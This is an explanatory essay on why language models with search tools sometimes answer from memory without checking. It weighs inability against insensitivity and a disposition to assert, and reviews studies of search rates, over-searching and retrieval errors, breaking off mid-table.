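# When a language model answers without checking a source: missing ability or a disposition to assert

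## What is the difference between being unable to check and not being inclined to?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Much of what the writing contained about the world ends up in the weights, so the model can name the capital of Peru or the author of *Middlemarch* from memory, without looking it up. The weights stop changing when training ends, so this memory doesn't include anything that happens afterwards.

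Many current systems can also look things up. Developers connect a model to tools, such as a web search or a calculator, and describe them in text that the model receives before the user's question. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call instead of an answer. This is a short formatted request that gives the tool's name and, for a search, the words to search for. Software outside the model runs the search and adds the results to the model's working text, and the model continues from there. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) that a chatbot's web interface may not display a call to an outside retrieval system, so you need the log to tell whether a lookup happened. Usually nothing forces the model to make the call, so whether a search runs depends on what the model writes for each question.

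Suppose a user asks a model that can search the web who the clerk of a small rural county is. The old clerk retired last year, and the elected successor's name is on the front page of the county's website, where one search would find it. The model confidently names the old clerk, and the log contains no tool call. The user didn't ask for a search, so this is the model's default behaviour.

The wrong name does not reveal what went wrong. At least three explanations fit it:

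- (a) The model cannot check. It writes poor search queries, or it reads the county's page and still comes away with the wrong name.
- (b) The model can search and read well enough, but it cannot tell that its memory is unreliable here. The question about the clerk gets the same treatment as a question about the capital of Peru.
- (c) The model can search and read, it registers that the remembered name is doubtful, and it answers anyway.

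A model "registers" doubt, in the sense used here, when its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, carry information about how likely it is to succeed. This does not assume that the model feels doubt. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found such information using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from activations. On mathematics problems, the probes could predict how likely a model was to succeed from activations recorded before it began to answer, though they predicted less well as the models reasoned at greater length. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is related, and researchers can measure it without examining activations. Neither the probe results nor calibration establishes whether the information affects what the model does next. Under explanation (c), it has too little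 effect to make the model search.

A single wrong name is also weak evidence for any of the three explanations. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed test item as an observation, not yet a diagnosis, since the cause may be an unstable generation, ambiguous wording or an error in how the scoring software read the answer. A better test would ask about many clerks in many counties, several times each. If the model searches on nineteen occasions out of twenty, its failure to search on the other was probably an accident.

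If the failure recurs, an evaluator can begin to narrow down the cause by supplying the missing step. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, compares a model's performance on a task with no help, with the task's prerequisites correctly filled in, and with those prerequisites deliberately corrupted. In the clerk example, filling in the prerequisites means pasting the county's current page into the conversation. If the model still gives the old name, it has trouble reading, which is explanation (a). If it now gives the new name, reading is not the problem, but its search queries might still be bad, and (b) and (c) remain open.

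The three explanations describe a model's present state, whereas training that rewarded quick answers would explain how the model got that way, so it is not a fourth alternative. Suppose training gave credit for right answers and none for looking things up, on questions that memory mostly covered. The model might never learn to separate clerks from capitals, because the difference did not affect its reward, and that would be (b). It might equally develop activations that do separate them, but with no influence from that separation on whether it calls a tool, and that would be (c). The first model would need a signal that it lacks, while the second would need its existing signal connected to the search tool. Evidence about incentives therefore helps to explain how (b) or (c) arose, but does little to show which one is present.

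### What it means for a model to be able to check

The most prominent philosophical account of ability is conditional. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Abilities* (2010), a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to machine learning. Roughly, a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Their full definition requires some set of background conditions in which, reliably across many queries, the model's output succeeds at X if aiming at X is the best explanation of that output. Background conditions include the prompt's wording and the procedure for sampling words from the model's predictions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adds the tools available and the budget of text or queries that the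 evaluator allows.

The word "reliably" is there because people with an ability sometimes fail. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses can still putt. The clause about trying is there because Harding and Sharadin want to rule out coincidental successes. They imagine an appraiser who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has memorised the label of every vase in the test. He has shown that he can recognise the vases, but not that he can detect a forgery. Similarly, if the old clerk had stayed in office, the model's answer would have been correct, but it would not have been evidence that the model can check.

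The clause also applies to apparent failures. The evaluation procedure that Harding and Sharadin propose discards every output that was not an attempt at the task before counting successes. It would discard the answer about the clerk because the model did not attempt a check, so the answer counts neither for nor against the model's capability. This is perhaps the conditional account's most useful contribution here, and it depends entirely on being able to say what counts as an attempt by a language model.

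Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test: an output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the input changes in ways that matter to X, and stays the same when the input changes in ways that don't. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to output 57 for every question fails the first half of the test. In the county clerk example, the relevant input is the name on the county's website. If that name changes, a model that checks will give the new one, but a model that answers from memory will give the same name as before, and it is hard to describe that as trying to check.

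Harding and Sharadin deliberately use a thin notion of trying, which stays neutral on whether models are agents. The encyclopedia entry, by contrast, reserves the word "ability" for agents. Harding and Sharadin concede that their test cannot distinguish two tasks that lead to the same behaviour in all conditions, and that the "best explanation" is hard to judge because models' inner workings are opaque. There is also a sampling problem. If a model attempts a task only on a narrow range of questions, a high success rate on those questions supports only a weak claim about the rest. For example, if a model searches for football results and almost nothing else, we would learn little from its success about how it handles county websites.

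An old objection to conditional accounts is that the person may have been unable to try in the first place. Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, who would take one if he chose to but is unable to choose to. The conditional is true of him, yet he cannot take the sweet. Harding and Sharadin face the same problem with a hypothetical model whose developers have trained it so thoroughly against some behaviour that no prompt brings out an attempt. It seems wrong to say that this model can still do the thing. One amendment they consider requires that some suitable action be practically available. For a model that produces only text, they suggest reading availability as the probability of the text that would carry out the action. On that reading, a tendency can gradually become an incapacity. If the probability of a search call is close to zero under every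 prompt anyone has thought of, the claim that the model could check if it tried has very little content.

### Competence, performance and elicitation

In 1965 Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, what the speaker actually says, including slips and abandoned sentences. Cognitive scientists apply the distinction well beyond language. If a child fails a counting test because she misunderstood the instructions, her failure is weak evidence about whether she can count. Harding and Sharadin argue that evaluations of models regularly fail to separate competence from performance, even though changing the prompt can shift a model's scores considerably while its weights stay the same.

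The parallel explains why failing under one set of conditions does not prove that a model lacks a capability, and why it makes sense to define capability by what a model reliably succeeds at under conditions that bring out its best performance. But the parallel is limited, because the textbook examples of performance failure are lapses caused by tiredness or bad light. When a model doesn't use its search tool on hundreds of similar questions, its behaviour is regular enough to predict, and that regularity needs to be explained.

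Elicitation means changing a model's prompt, settings or training to bring out an ability that its default behaviour does not show. Harding and Sharadin's account separates two ways this can work. Some changes make the model more likely to attempt a task, such as including a few worked examples in the prompt to establish which task is wanted. Others make the model more likely to succeed once it makes an attempt, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. The instruction "Search the web before you answer" makes the model more likely to attempt a check, while advice on how to tell an official county page from an out-of-date directory makes that check more likely to succeed.

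Training is the contentious way to elicit an ability, since enough of it can give a model an ability it never had. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (directly adjusting the activations) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Harding and Sharadin regard the retrained model as strictly a different model, but they accept that if very little training is enough, that is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. Their rule seems more practical, though it leaves open how little training that must be.

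### A disposition without an intention

Saying that a model is disposed to answer without checking does not imply that it wants to save effort or mislead anyone. The entry *Dispositions* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how philosophers usually specify a disposition by a stimulus and a characteristic manifestation. A glass, for example, is disposed to shatter (the manifestation) when struck (the stimulus), and it has this disposition even if it is never struck. For the model, the stimulus is an ordinary question whose answer may have changed since training, with a search tool available and no instruction to use it. The manifestation is a definite answer with no tool call. The disposition is a stable pattern across many such questions.

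The stimulus needs careful wording. A fragile glass wrapped in packing does not break when struck, and philosophers disagree about whether it is still disposed to break when struck or only disposed to break when struck without the packing. The same question arises for models. If a company puts an instruction to search at the start of every conversation, the model finds the new clerk, but without that instruction it may well name last year's clerk again. Adding "with no special instruction to check" to the description of the disposition avoids the dispute, which is why default behaviour matters so much to the definition.

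Researchers who measure such tendencies call them propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. It gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but still assigns them badly because of a bias about age or gender. One of the propensities in its formal model is "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to pronounce on things one does not know. The paper also notes that a propensity, unlike a capability, can do harm when it is too strong as well as when it is too weak. A model that ran a web search to add two and two would have the opposite fault from one that answers without checking when it should check.

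### Knowing when to check is also an ability

The psychology of thinking suggests that a failure to check can have a cause other than inability or disposition. In *Beyond Abilities* (1993), Perkins, Jay and Tishman argued that good thinking depends on the inclination to think in a certain way, sensitivity to the occasions that call for it, and the ability to do it. In a talk reported by the Harvard Gazette in *What makes a thinker* (2011), Perkins described sensitivity as being alert enough to detect the moments when there is something to question. These three factors closely match the explanations in the county clerk example, where (a) is a lack of ability, (b) a lack of sensitivity to occasion, and (c) a lack of inclination. A lack of inclination doesn't imply a motive, since Perkins and his colleagues allow that an inclination may reflect habit or policy.

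Their vocabulary differs from the one used for models, because they call all three elements together, abilities included, a disposition. Other philosophers hold that an ability is itself a disposition to succeed when one tries. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) examines this view and argues that it has some of the same problems as the older conditional account. So "ability" and "disposition" are not natural opposites, and whether they contrast depends largely on how one uses the words.

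More importantly, people can be good or bad at noticing when a check is needed. A bookkeeper who adds perfectly but never notices which totals look wrong will make a poor auditor, and it would be odd to blame this on reluctance. Some philosophers similarly define skill partly by strategic control, the capacity to adapt what one is doing to the circumstances. A model that fits explanation (b) searches competently but is bad at judging when to search, so whether it "can check" depends on whether the evaluator's task includes that judgment.

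Two tests can show the difference. In one, the evaluator asks a hundred questions about local offices that have recently changed hands, tells the model to search each time, and counts how often it gives the current name. In the other, the evaluator mixes the same questions with a hundred that the model reliably gets right from memory, gives no instruction, and counts how often the model searches for the office questions and answers the rest without searching. A model could do very well on the instructed test and no better than chance on the mixed one. It would then be able to check but would not pick out the questions that need checking.

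An evaluator cannot tell from the mixed test whether the poor result comes from (b) or (c), because either kind of model would fail to use the search tool on the same questions and give the same names of retired officials. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs evidence about whether the model had any information, before it answered, that its memory of the clerk was likely to be wrong.

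## When is answering without checking a mistake, and how often does it happen?

A model that looked up every answer would be slow and expensive, and for a question like the capital of Peru, the search would almost never change the answer. So a missing tool call is not a mistake in itself. We need a standard for when it is one, which weighs the benefit of checking against the time and money it would take.

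### When a check is worth its cost

Take a class of similar questions. Suppose a model gets a fraction *m* of them right from memory and a fraction *k* right after checking. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong answer and *c* the cost of a check, in the same units. Answering from memory then has an expected cost of (1 − *m*) × *L* per question. Checking has an expected cost of (1 − *k*) × *L* + *c*, because the model pays for the check every time and is still sometimes wrong. Checking is the cheaper policy when

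(*k* − *m*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong answer loses 10 points and a check loses 1. If checking raises accuracy from 0.95 to 0.97, it saves 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points per question on average, which is less than the 1 point it loses, so the model should answer from memory. If checking raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.90, it saves 3 points on average, so the model should check. With these penalties, checking is worthwhile when it raises accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

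The rule depends on how much searching improves the answer, so a poor memory alone does not justify a search. Tool necessity, meaning whether a given model needs a tool for a given question, depends only on how reliably the model answers without one. A model could badly need a tool and still gain nothing from searching if the search engine returns useless results.

The rule also applies to classes of questions, so giving an answer that happens to be right can still be a mistake. For example, if county clerks change often enough, naming the clerk from memory is a mistake even when the name is correct.

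The simple version leaves out abstention. Suppose "I don't know" gives the user a loss of 3, because the question is still open. In the second example, the average loss is 4 for answering from memory, 3 for abstaining and 2 for checking. Abstaining is then better than answering from memory, and checking is better than both. Whoever scores a model's answers during training may assign very different losses than a user would.

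### Questions whose answers have changed

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) measured how often commercial models use their built-in search tools without being asked. The August 2026 revision covers two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Each model could search up to twice per question, and the prompt asked for a concise answer but did not mention search.

Kale used two sets of questions. The static set has 783 questions about facts tied to a specific date before the models' training cut-offs, such as who ran a certain foundation in 2016. Each model answered these once with search off and once with search available. The time-sensitive set has 288 questions similar to the one about the county clerk. Kale made these by rewriting static questions in the present tense ("Who is the current CEO of Company X?") and keeping those whose answers had changed since the cut-offs.

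| Model | Static: correct, search off | Static: correct, search available | Time-sensitive: share searched | Time-sensitive: correct, search available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 91.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 93.9% | 66.2% |

The models did not search on 6% to 12.5% of the time-sensitive questions, and all of those answers were wrong because the questions were designed so that a model's memory could only supply the old answer. When the models did search, they were right roughly 67% to 78% of the time. With the figures in the example above, an improvement that large easily justifies a search, so by the rule, not searching was a mistake.

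Missed searches also accounted for a minority of the errors, between a fifth and two fifths of the wrong answers across the four models. GPT-5 got about 82 of the 288 questions wrong and had not searched on 23 of those. Two annotators sorted a sample of the errors that followed a search. For GPT-5-mini, they blamed a bad query in 45% of cases and bad sources in another 45%. In the other 11%, the model had found the right evidence and misused it. Most of the failures on these questions therefore look more like explanation (a), trouble carrying out the check, than like a failure to attempt one.

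Kale also tested the models without letting them choose whether to search. A script ran a Google search for every time-sensitive question, and the same model summarised the top two results and then answered. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. The script both eliminated missed searches and replaced the provider's search system, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. But if GPT-5 had answered all 23 of its unsearched questions correctly, its accuracy would have reached only about 79%, against 91% with the script, so the rest of the gain must come from better retrieval.

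### Questions the model might already know

With search off, the models missed between a quarter and three fifths of the static questions. Kale treats these questions as answerable without a search because the facts are older than the models' cut-offs, but a model may not have learned a fact even if it has been public for years. Many of the searches on these questions were therefore worth making.

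The models were fairly selective about when to search. GPT-5-mini searched on 607 of the 783 questions. With search off, it had answered only about 40% of those 607 correctly, compared with 94% of the questions it chose to answer from memory. If one error is as bad as ten checks, checking is worthwhile only when it raises accuracy by more than ten percentage points. GPT-5-mini was therefore right not to check the second group, where even a perfect check could have raised accuracy by only six points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 79% of the questions it didn't search, so a good check would probably have been worthwhile there.

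Searching corrected 246 of GPT-5-mini's wrong answers but made 26 of its right answers wrong. Accuracy was also lower when a model searched twice than when it searched once, and Kale takes the decline on static questions as a sign that unnecessary retrieval can do harm. A simpler explanation for much of the decline is that models search more on harder questions.

Both companies charge one cent per search, and the models made about one search per question. At that price, making search available on static questions is worth the money if a wrong answer costs more than about three cents with GPT-5-mini, or about seven cents with GPT-5, which has a better memory. These figures leave out the delay and the cost of processing the extra text. Even so, a wrong answer to a serious question probably costs more than that.

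Kale asked the models to rate their confidence in each static answer from 0 to 1. With search off, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.08 to 0.14, which is fairly good calibration. With search available, the gap grew to 0.17 to 0.27 and the models became overconfident. Kale concludes that searching only when confidence is low is efficient, but that confidence is unreliable once the model has a search tool. The models stated their confidence with the final answer, after any search, so these figures cannot show that low confidence caused a model to search.

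### The effect of wording

Kale's rewritten questions often contained phrases such as "currently" or "as of now", which hint that a search is needed. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested models without such hints. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed was after the models' cut-offs, and 200 about widely known facts. Every question included the option "Not enough information to answer".

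GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only 1% of the well-known ones. But 58% of the news questions contained a word such as "recent" or a year such as 2025, and almost none of the well-known ones did. The two models searched on 98% to 99% of the news questions with such a cue, while on those without one GPT-5 mini searched 82% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 77%. So part of what looks like a model judging the limits of its knowledge is sensitivity to particular words. "Who is the clerk of this county?" contains no such cue, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how often the models would search on a question like that.

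Missed searches led to few false answers on the news questions. GPT-5 mini didn't search for 17 of the 200 questions and got only two of those wrong, because it abstained on some and could guess others from the answer options. Kale's questions were open-ended, so they had no options to guess from.

Mistral Small, by contrast, searched on 39 of 191 news questions and was right on 38 of them. On the other 152, it abstained 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and answered wrongly 20 times. When it abstained, the model may have registered a gap in its knowledge without using the tool that could fill it, which would fit explanation (c). Pathirage and Srijomkwan caution that the model might just abstain often in general. That seems doubtful because, with no search tool, it abstained on 43% of the news questions and at most 0.5% of the well-known ones, though the wording may have helped it there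 too.

The study has serious flaws, most of which the paper lists. Its software recorded every Gemini response as a search, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's search results may never have reached its final answers, so the search data for both models are unusable. Mistral Small and Grok were instructed to search only for current or obscure information, but GPT-5 mini did not receive this instruction because of an error. The instruction may partly explain why Mistral searched so little, although Grok also received it and searched freely.

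### How often models search on ordinary requests

Factual quizzes are a small part of what people ask chatbots. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent four models the same 1,000 opening messages from conversations donated by real users. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok-4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Unless the models' memories and search tools differ enormously, some of them must be searching far too little or far too much.

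To see whether the searches helped, Amani and colleagues disabled search and had each model re-answer the messages for which it had searched. Other language models scored the answers out of 5. GPT-5.3-chat's average score for factual accuracy was 3.50 with search and 2.81 without. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched the most, scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41), although its answers were more complete with search. These scores are rough, because the automated scores came within one point of human ones only 67% to 77% of the time.

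Answers to the messages for which the models chose not to search scored higher still, and Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need the web. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the rule for checking depends on how much a search would have improved those answers, and none of the study's three conditions forces a search for them. GPT-5.3-chat answered 860 messages without searching and averaged 3.97 for factual accuracy on them, so there was room for improvement.

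GPT-5.3-chat's low search rate might have come from OpenAI's standing instructions to the model. Amani and colleagues tested this by swapping search instructions between OpenAI models, using versions that other people had reconstructed and published. The older o4-mini searched on 634 of the 1,000 messages with its own instructions and on 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own instructions and on 169 with those of o4-mini. Instructions clearly matter, but most of the difference between the models remained when both had the same instructions, as we would expect if each model has its own disposition to search.

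These rates go out of date quickly. In the donated conversations, the share of replies that involved a search rose over time on all four platforms. The newest model in any of these measurements is Grok-4.3, which xAI released in May 2026.

### The same prompt on different days

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." *Wired* called this expected behaviour, because the model's training data ended in September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article for the *Columbia Journalism Review*. When its researchers gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly.

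OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center attributes the first failure to an inconsistent decision about when to search. That is plausible, and the second run shows that the product could find the answer when it searched. But one prompt run twice is too little to estimate how often this happens. Far more coverage was also available by 5 January, and OpenAI could have adjusted the product around the model between the two runs.

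In a consumer product, the model may not control whether a search runs, which complicates all three explanations of a missed search. According to CJR, companies use automated routing to choose which queries get a live search, because searches cost money and take time, and they do not disclose how the routing works. The search company Perplexity, whose system also denied that the capture had happened, told *Wired* that it had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it fewer computing resources. If that is right, the false answer may be weak evidence about the model's ability to assess its own knowledge. Anyone studying the model's own choices should use the developer interface, as Kale did, and confirm from the log that the search tool was available.

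### Searching when it does not help

Unnecessary searching also has drawbacks. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool on 1,188 questions, half of which have no proper answer. Some of these ask about things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", or leave out something essential, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state. The right response is to abstain or ask for clarification. The other half are answerable questions matched to these in length and content.

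With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of that fall. Its rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly. So search helped most of these models much more than it hurt them.

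Models seem to answer unanswerable questions because of what their searches return. People seldom write pages to record that something is unknown, and only 13% to 22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Six of the models abstained about 90% of the time or more when all the relevant documents indicated this, but less than 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support some answer. The two groups of questions may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the documents caused the difference. Xie and colleagues also added documents to the collection that pointed out the lack of an answer, but abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool ranked the new documents too low.

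More effort brought little benefit either. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 74.1% to 74.6%, while the computation used per correct response nearly tripled. In terms of the rule, *c* rose and *k* barely changed. When they allowed o4-mini more searches per question, accuracy levelled off after about seven searches and correct abstention kept falling.

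A single search on an unanswerable question may be worthwhile, since sometimes the model has to look to find out that nobody knows. It is a mistake to keep searching or to accept whatever turns up. Making the model search every time, to fix missed searches, would make both errors more common. A milder remedy is to tell the model that it may abstain, which raised correct abstention by ten points on average in six models and lowered answer accuracy by 1.5.

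### From a rate to a single failure

Suppose the model that named the wrong clerk was GPT-5 mini, which searched on 82% of the news questions that contained no cue about time. Then the model very likely can call its search tool. But a search might not have found the new clerk, because models that search still get many answers wrong.

We also can't tell from the 82% whether the failures happened by chance. The model might have an 82% chance of searching on each question, or it might always search on 82% of the questions and never on the rest. In the second case, we would want to know what the questions it never searches on have in common. Both Pathirage and Srijomkwan and Kale ran each question once per condition, so their results cannot separate these possibilities.

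It is also unclear which search rate applies to a question about a rural county office. GPT-5 mini searched on 1% of the well-known questions and 98% of the news questions with a cue, and this question does not closely resemble either kind. The model might treat the answer as a settled fact about local government or as something that changes with each election.

The rates provide the least evidence on whether explanation (b) or (c) is correct. GPT-5-mini's good choices on Kale's static questions suggest that something in the model distinguishes, at least on average, questions it can answer reliably from memory from those it can't. But the wording or obscurity of a question could produce much the same pattern, and a model that makes this distinction on average may still fail to make it for clerks. A closer test would measure how reliably the model answers each question from memory and compare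 that with its tool calls.

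## Does the model check well when it is told or forced to?

The most direct way to test explanation (a), that the model cannot check, is to make it check, either by telling it to search or by having software run the lookup and show it the result. We can't tell from how often a model searches whether it would have found the new clerk if it had searched.

The test is much more informative when the model succeeds than when it fails. Suppose the model names the former clerk by default, but gives the current clerk's name for 95 counties out of 100 when told to search first. One short instruction cannot teach a model to write search queries and read web pages, so the model already had the ability. If the instruction changes nothing, the model may lack the ability, or a different prompt might have brought it out. Trying more prompts without success makes a missing ability more likely, but can't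 prove it.

Successes also need careful interpretation, because a prompt can supply steps the model would otherwise have to work out. If the evaluator writes "Look at the list of elected officials on the county's website", a correct answer shows that the model can open a page and find a name on it, but the evaluator chose the source. A script that runs the search, like Kale's, tests even less. Kale's test showed that the models could usually read search results, but not that they could have found them.

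### Supplying the missing lookup

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) designed a task in which checking takes almost no skill. The model receives a small table of five candidates and a rule, for example that a candidate qualifies only if every named field is YES. One field reads NOT_SUPPLIED. The prompt explains that this means unknown, not false, forbids unstated assumptions, gives the exact location of the missing field, and allows one lookup. The model must finish by either declaring one candidate "established" or answering "not established". Declaring a candidate "established" is correct only if exactly one qualifies.

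In one case, Lucas has three YES fields, while Emma has two and a missing value. Lucas is the answer if the missing value is NO, but if it is YES, both qualify and there is no single answer. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, wrote in its reasoning that a YES for Emma would mean both candidates qualified. It then wrote that Emma should not count because she could not be confirmed, and it gave Lucas as the established answer without looking up the field.

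An unsupported claim is a definite answer that the evidence visible to the model does not establish, whether or not it is true. Bronder's software detects these claims by trying every value the missing field could have. If different values lead to different correct answers, and the model has declared a candidate established without looking at the field, the claim is unsupported. The software never uses the hidden value, so it treats a lucky guess the same as a wrong one.

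Bronder ran 256 prompts twice each, with different random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices a model makes when picking each word. Qwen looked up the field in 469 of its 512 responses and made an unsupported claim in 33. Gemma 4, a model from Google, looked it up in all 512 of its responses and made no unsupported claims.

Bronder then replayed Qwen's 33 failures. The software restored the conversation to the point where the model had given its answer, added a lookup result, and let the model continue. It did this three times per failure, changing only one character of the result:

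- When the result showed that the answer was not established, Qwen withdrew it in 33 cases out of 33.
- When the result supported the answer, Qwen kept it in 33 out of 33.
- When the result contained no value for the field, Qwen also kept its answer in 33 out of 33.

Without the empty result, we could not have ruled out that Qwen reconsidered just because it had another turn. The empty result also exposed the further fault that Qwen never switched to "not established", even though the lookup had returned no information and that answer was still available.

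In an earlier experiment, Bronder tested an automatic checking rule on 64 cases that needed a lookup. Qwen obtained the evidence itself in 41 of them, made an unsupported claim in 21, and answered "not established" in the other two. Whenever the software detected an unsupported claim, it ran the lookup and gave Qwen the result. Qwen then corrected all ten claims that were wrong and kept all eleven that were right by luck, so the number of correct answers rose from 54 to 64. This took 21 extra lookups.

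The rule would be hard to use elsewhere because it depends on software that can list every possible value of the missing fact and work out what follows from each. That is easy for a table of YES and NO values but not for most questions people ask a chatbot. Bronder also did not measure how often the rule would trigger unnecessary lookups in ordinary use.

### A lapse or a disposition?

On this task, explanation (a) does not fit Qwen. The model made the lookup in 92% of its responses, and it used the evidence correctly every time the software supplied it after a failure. But the prompt specified exactly what was missing and where to find it, so the result doesn't show that Qwen can write a good search query or choose between websites.

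The random seeds help show whether a model fails by chance or always fails on particular questions, which the search rates left open. Qwen's 33 failures came from 31 of the 256 prompts. It failed on 29 of those prompts under only one of their two seeds, and on the other two under both. If every response independently had the same 33 in 512 chance of failing, we would expect about 31 prompts with one failure and one prompt with two. Some prompts may be somewhat riskier than others, but at most two could be prompts on which Qwen always fails.

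In this experiment, Qwen was disposed to check, and its failures look more like occasional lapses. In the printed example, it seems to have made a reasoning error, treating "cannot be confirmed" as "does not count". But in the earlier experiment, Qwen made unsupported claims in 21 of 64 responses, which is too many to dismiss as accidents. Both experiments used the same weights, so the difference presumably comes from the tasks or the wording of the prompts.

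Gemma's perfect record is also hard to interpret. All its cases needed a lookup, so Gemma may have called the tool because it detected that need, or it may call a tool whenever one is available. Bronder also ran it with sampling settings recommended for Qwen. The study is a single-author preprint, a language model drafted the manuscript, and the data are not yet public. It covers two families of artificial tasks, so its failure rates are not estimates of how often deployed systems fail.

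### When the check itself goes wrong

Outside a task like Bronder's, the model has to find the evidence. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, mainly at Stanford University and the company Together AI, tested six commercial chatbots with web search over two weeks in February 2026. They asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC News stories, most of them less than a day old. Four of the six chatbots exceeded 90% accuracy. In a test with search turned off, accuracy was 51% to 61%, compared with 89% to 97% with search.

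*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes over 70% of the errors to retrieval problems. Retrieval failed in 38.8% of the errors, and in another 32.7% the sources were on the right topic but gave different details from the article behind the question. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi (79%), where the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet.

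These errors fit explanation (a), though the search engine may have caused them as much as the model did. BBC stories are also easy to find, and Suzgun and colleagues expect worse results for less prominent outlets. A rural county's website is probably harder to find than the BBC's.

In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested search agents, which are models set up to run many searches in a row, on harder questions. They first removed the tools to see how much the models already knew. Without them, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a well-known test of web browsing, where a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. Search added 28.5 percentage points for that model and 49.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, search added only 5.8 to 9.0 points for three of the models, perhaps because many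 of those questions depend more on reasoning than on finding a fact.

Fan and colleagues then gave the models a working search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer from its collection. The models solved an average of 6.2% of questions, far below the 26.1% they solved with no tools. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm answers they already have. The result doesn't fit that reading very well, because a model that searched only for confirmation could have kept its original answer when it found none. It seems more likely that irrelevant documents led the models away from correct answers, or that the models stopped offering answers they could not confirm. Giving up an unconfirmed guess is sometimes right, but a score that gives credit for one success in four attempts penalises it.

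The search records provide better evidence of a skill limit. More than half of the queries pursued ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Chatbots read BBC articles well, but that task is very different. A BBC question requires one detail from one article, while a BrowseComp question combines many clues, and a useful document may settle only one of them.

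Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions about obscure facts from the previous 90 days so that models couldn't rely on memory. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, eleven models averaged between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People who searched the web for at least two hours before giving up solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp, so the new questions are probably not inherently harder. Most of the models did about as well as people or better. Since people also failed most of the new questions, a model's failure on them is little reason to think that it can't find a name on the front page of a website.

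### When the tool always has the answer

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) removes the difficulty of searching by using simulated tools that always return the needed value. It has 750 questions that require a tool, in areas such as finance and medicine, and 250 control questions that a model should answer directly. The returned values were chosen to differ from what a model would probably remember, so the final answer shows whether the model used them. The prompt told all 19 models when to call a tool and when not to. A simple program and two language models classified each response.

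| Model | No valid tool call | Result ignored | Details invented | Needless call on control questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
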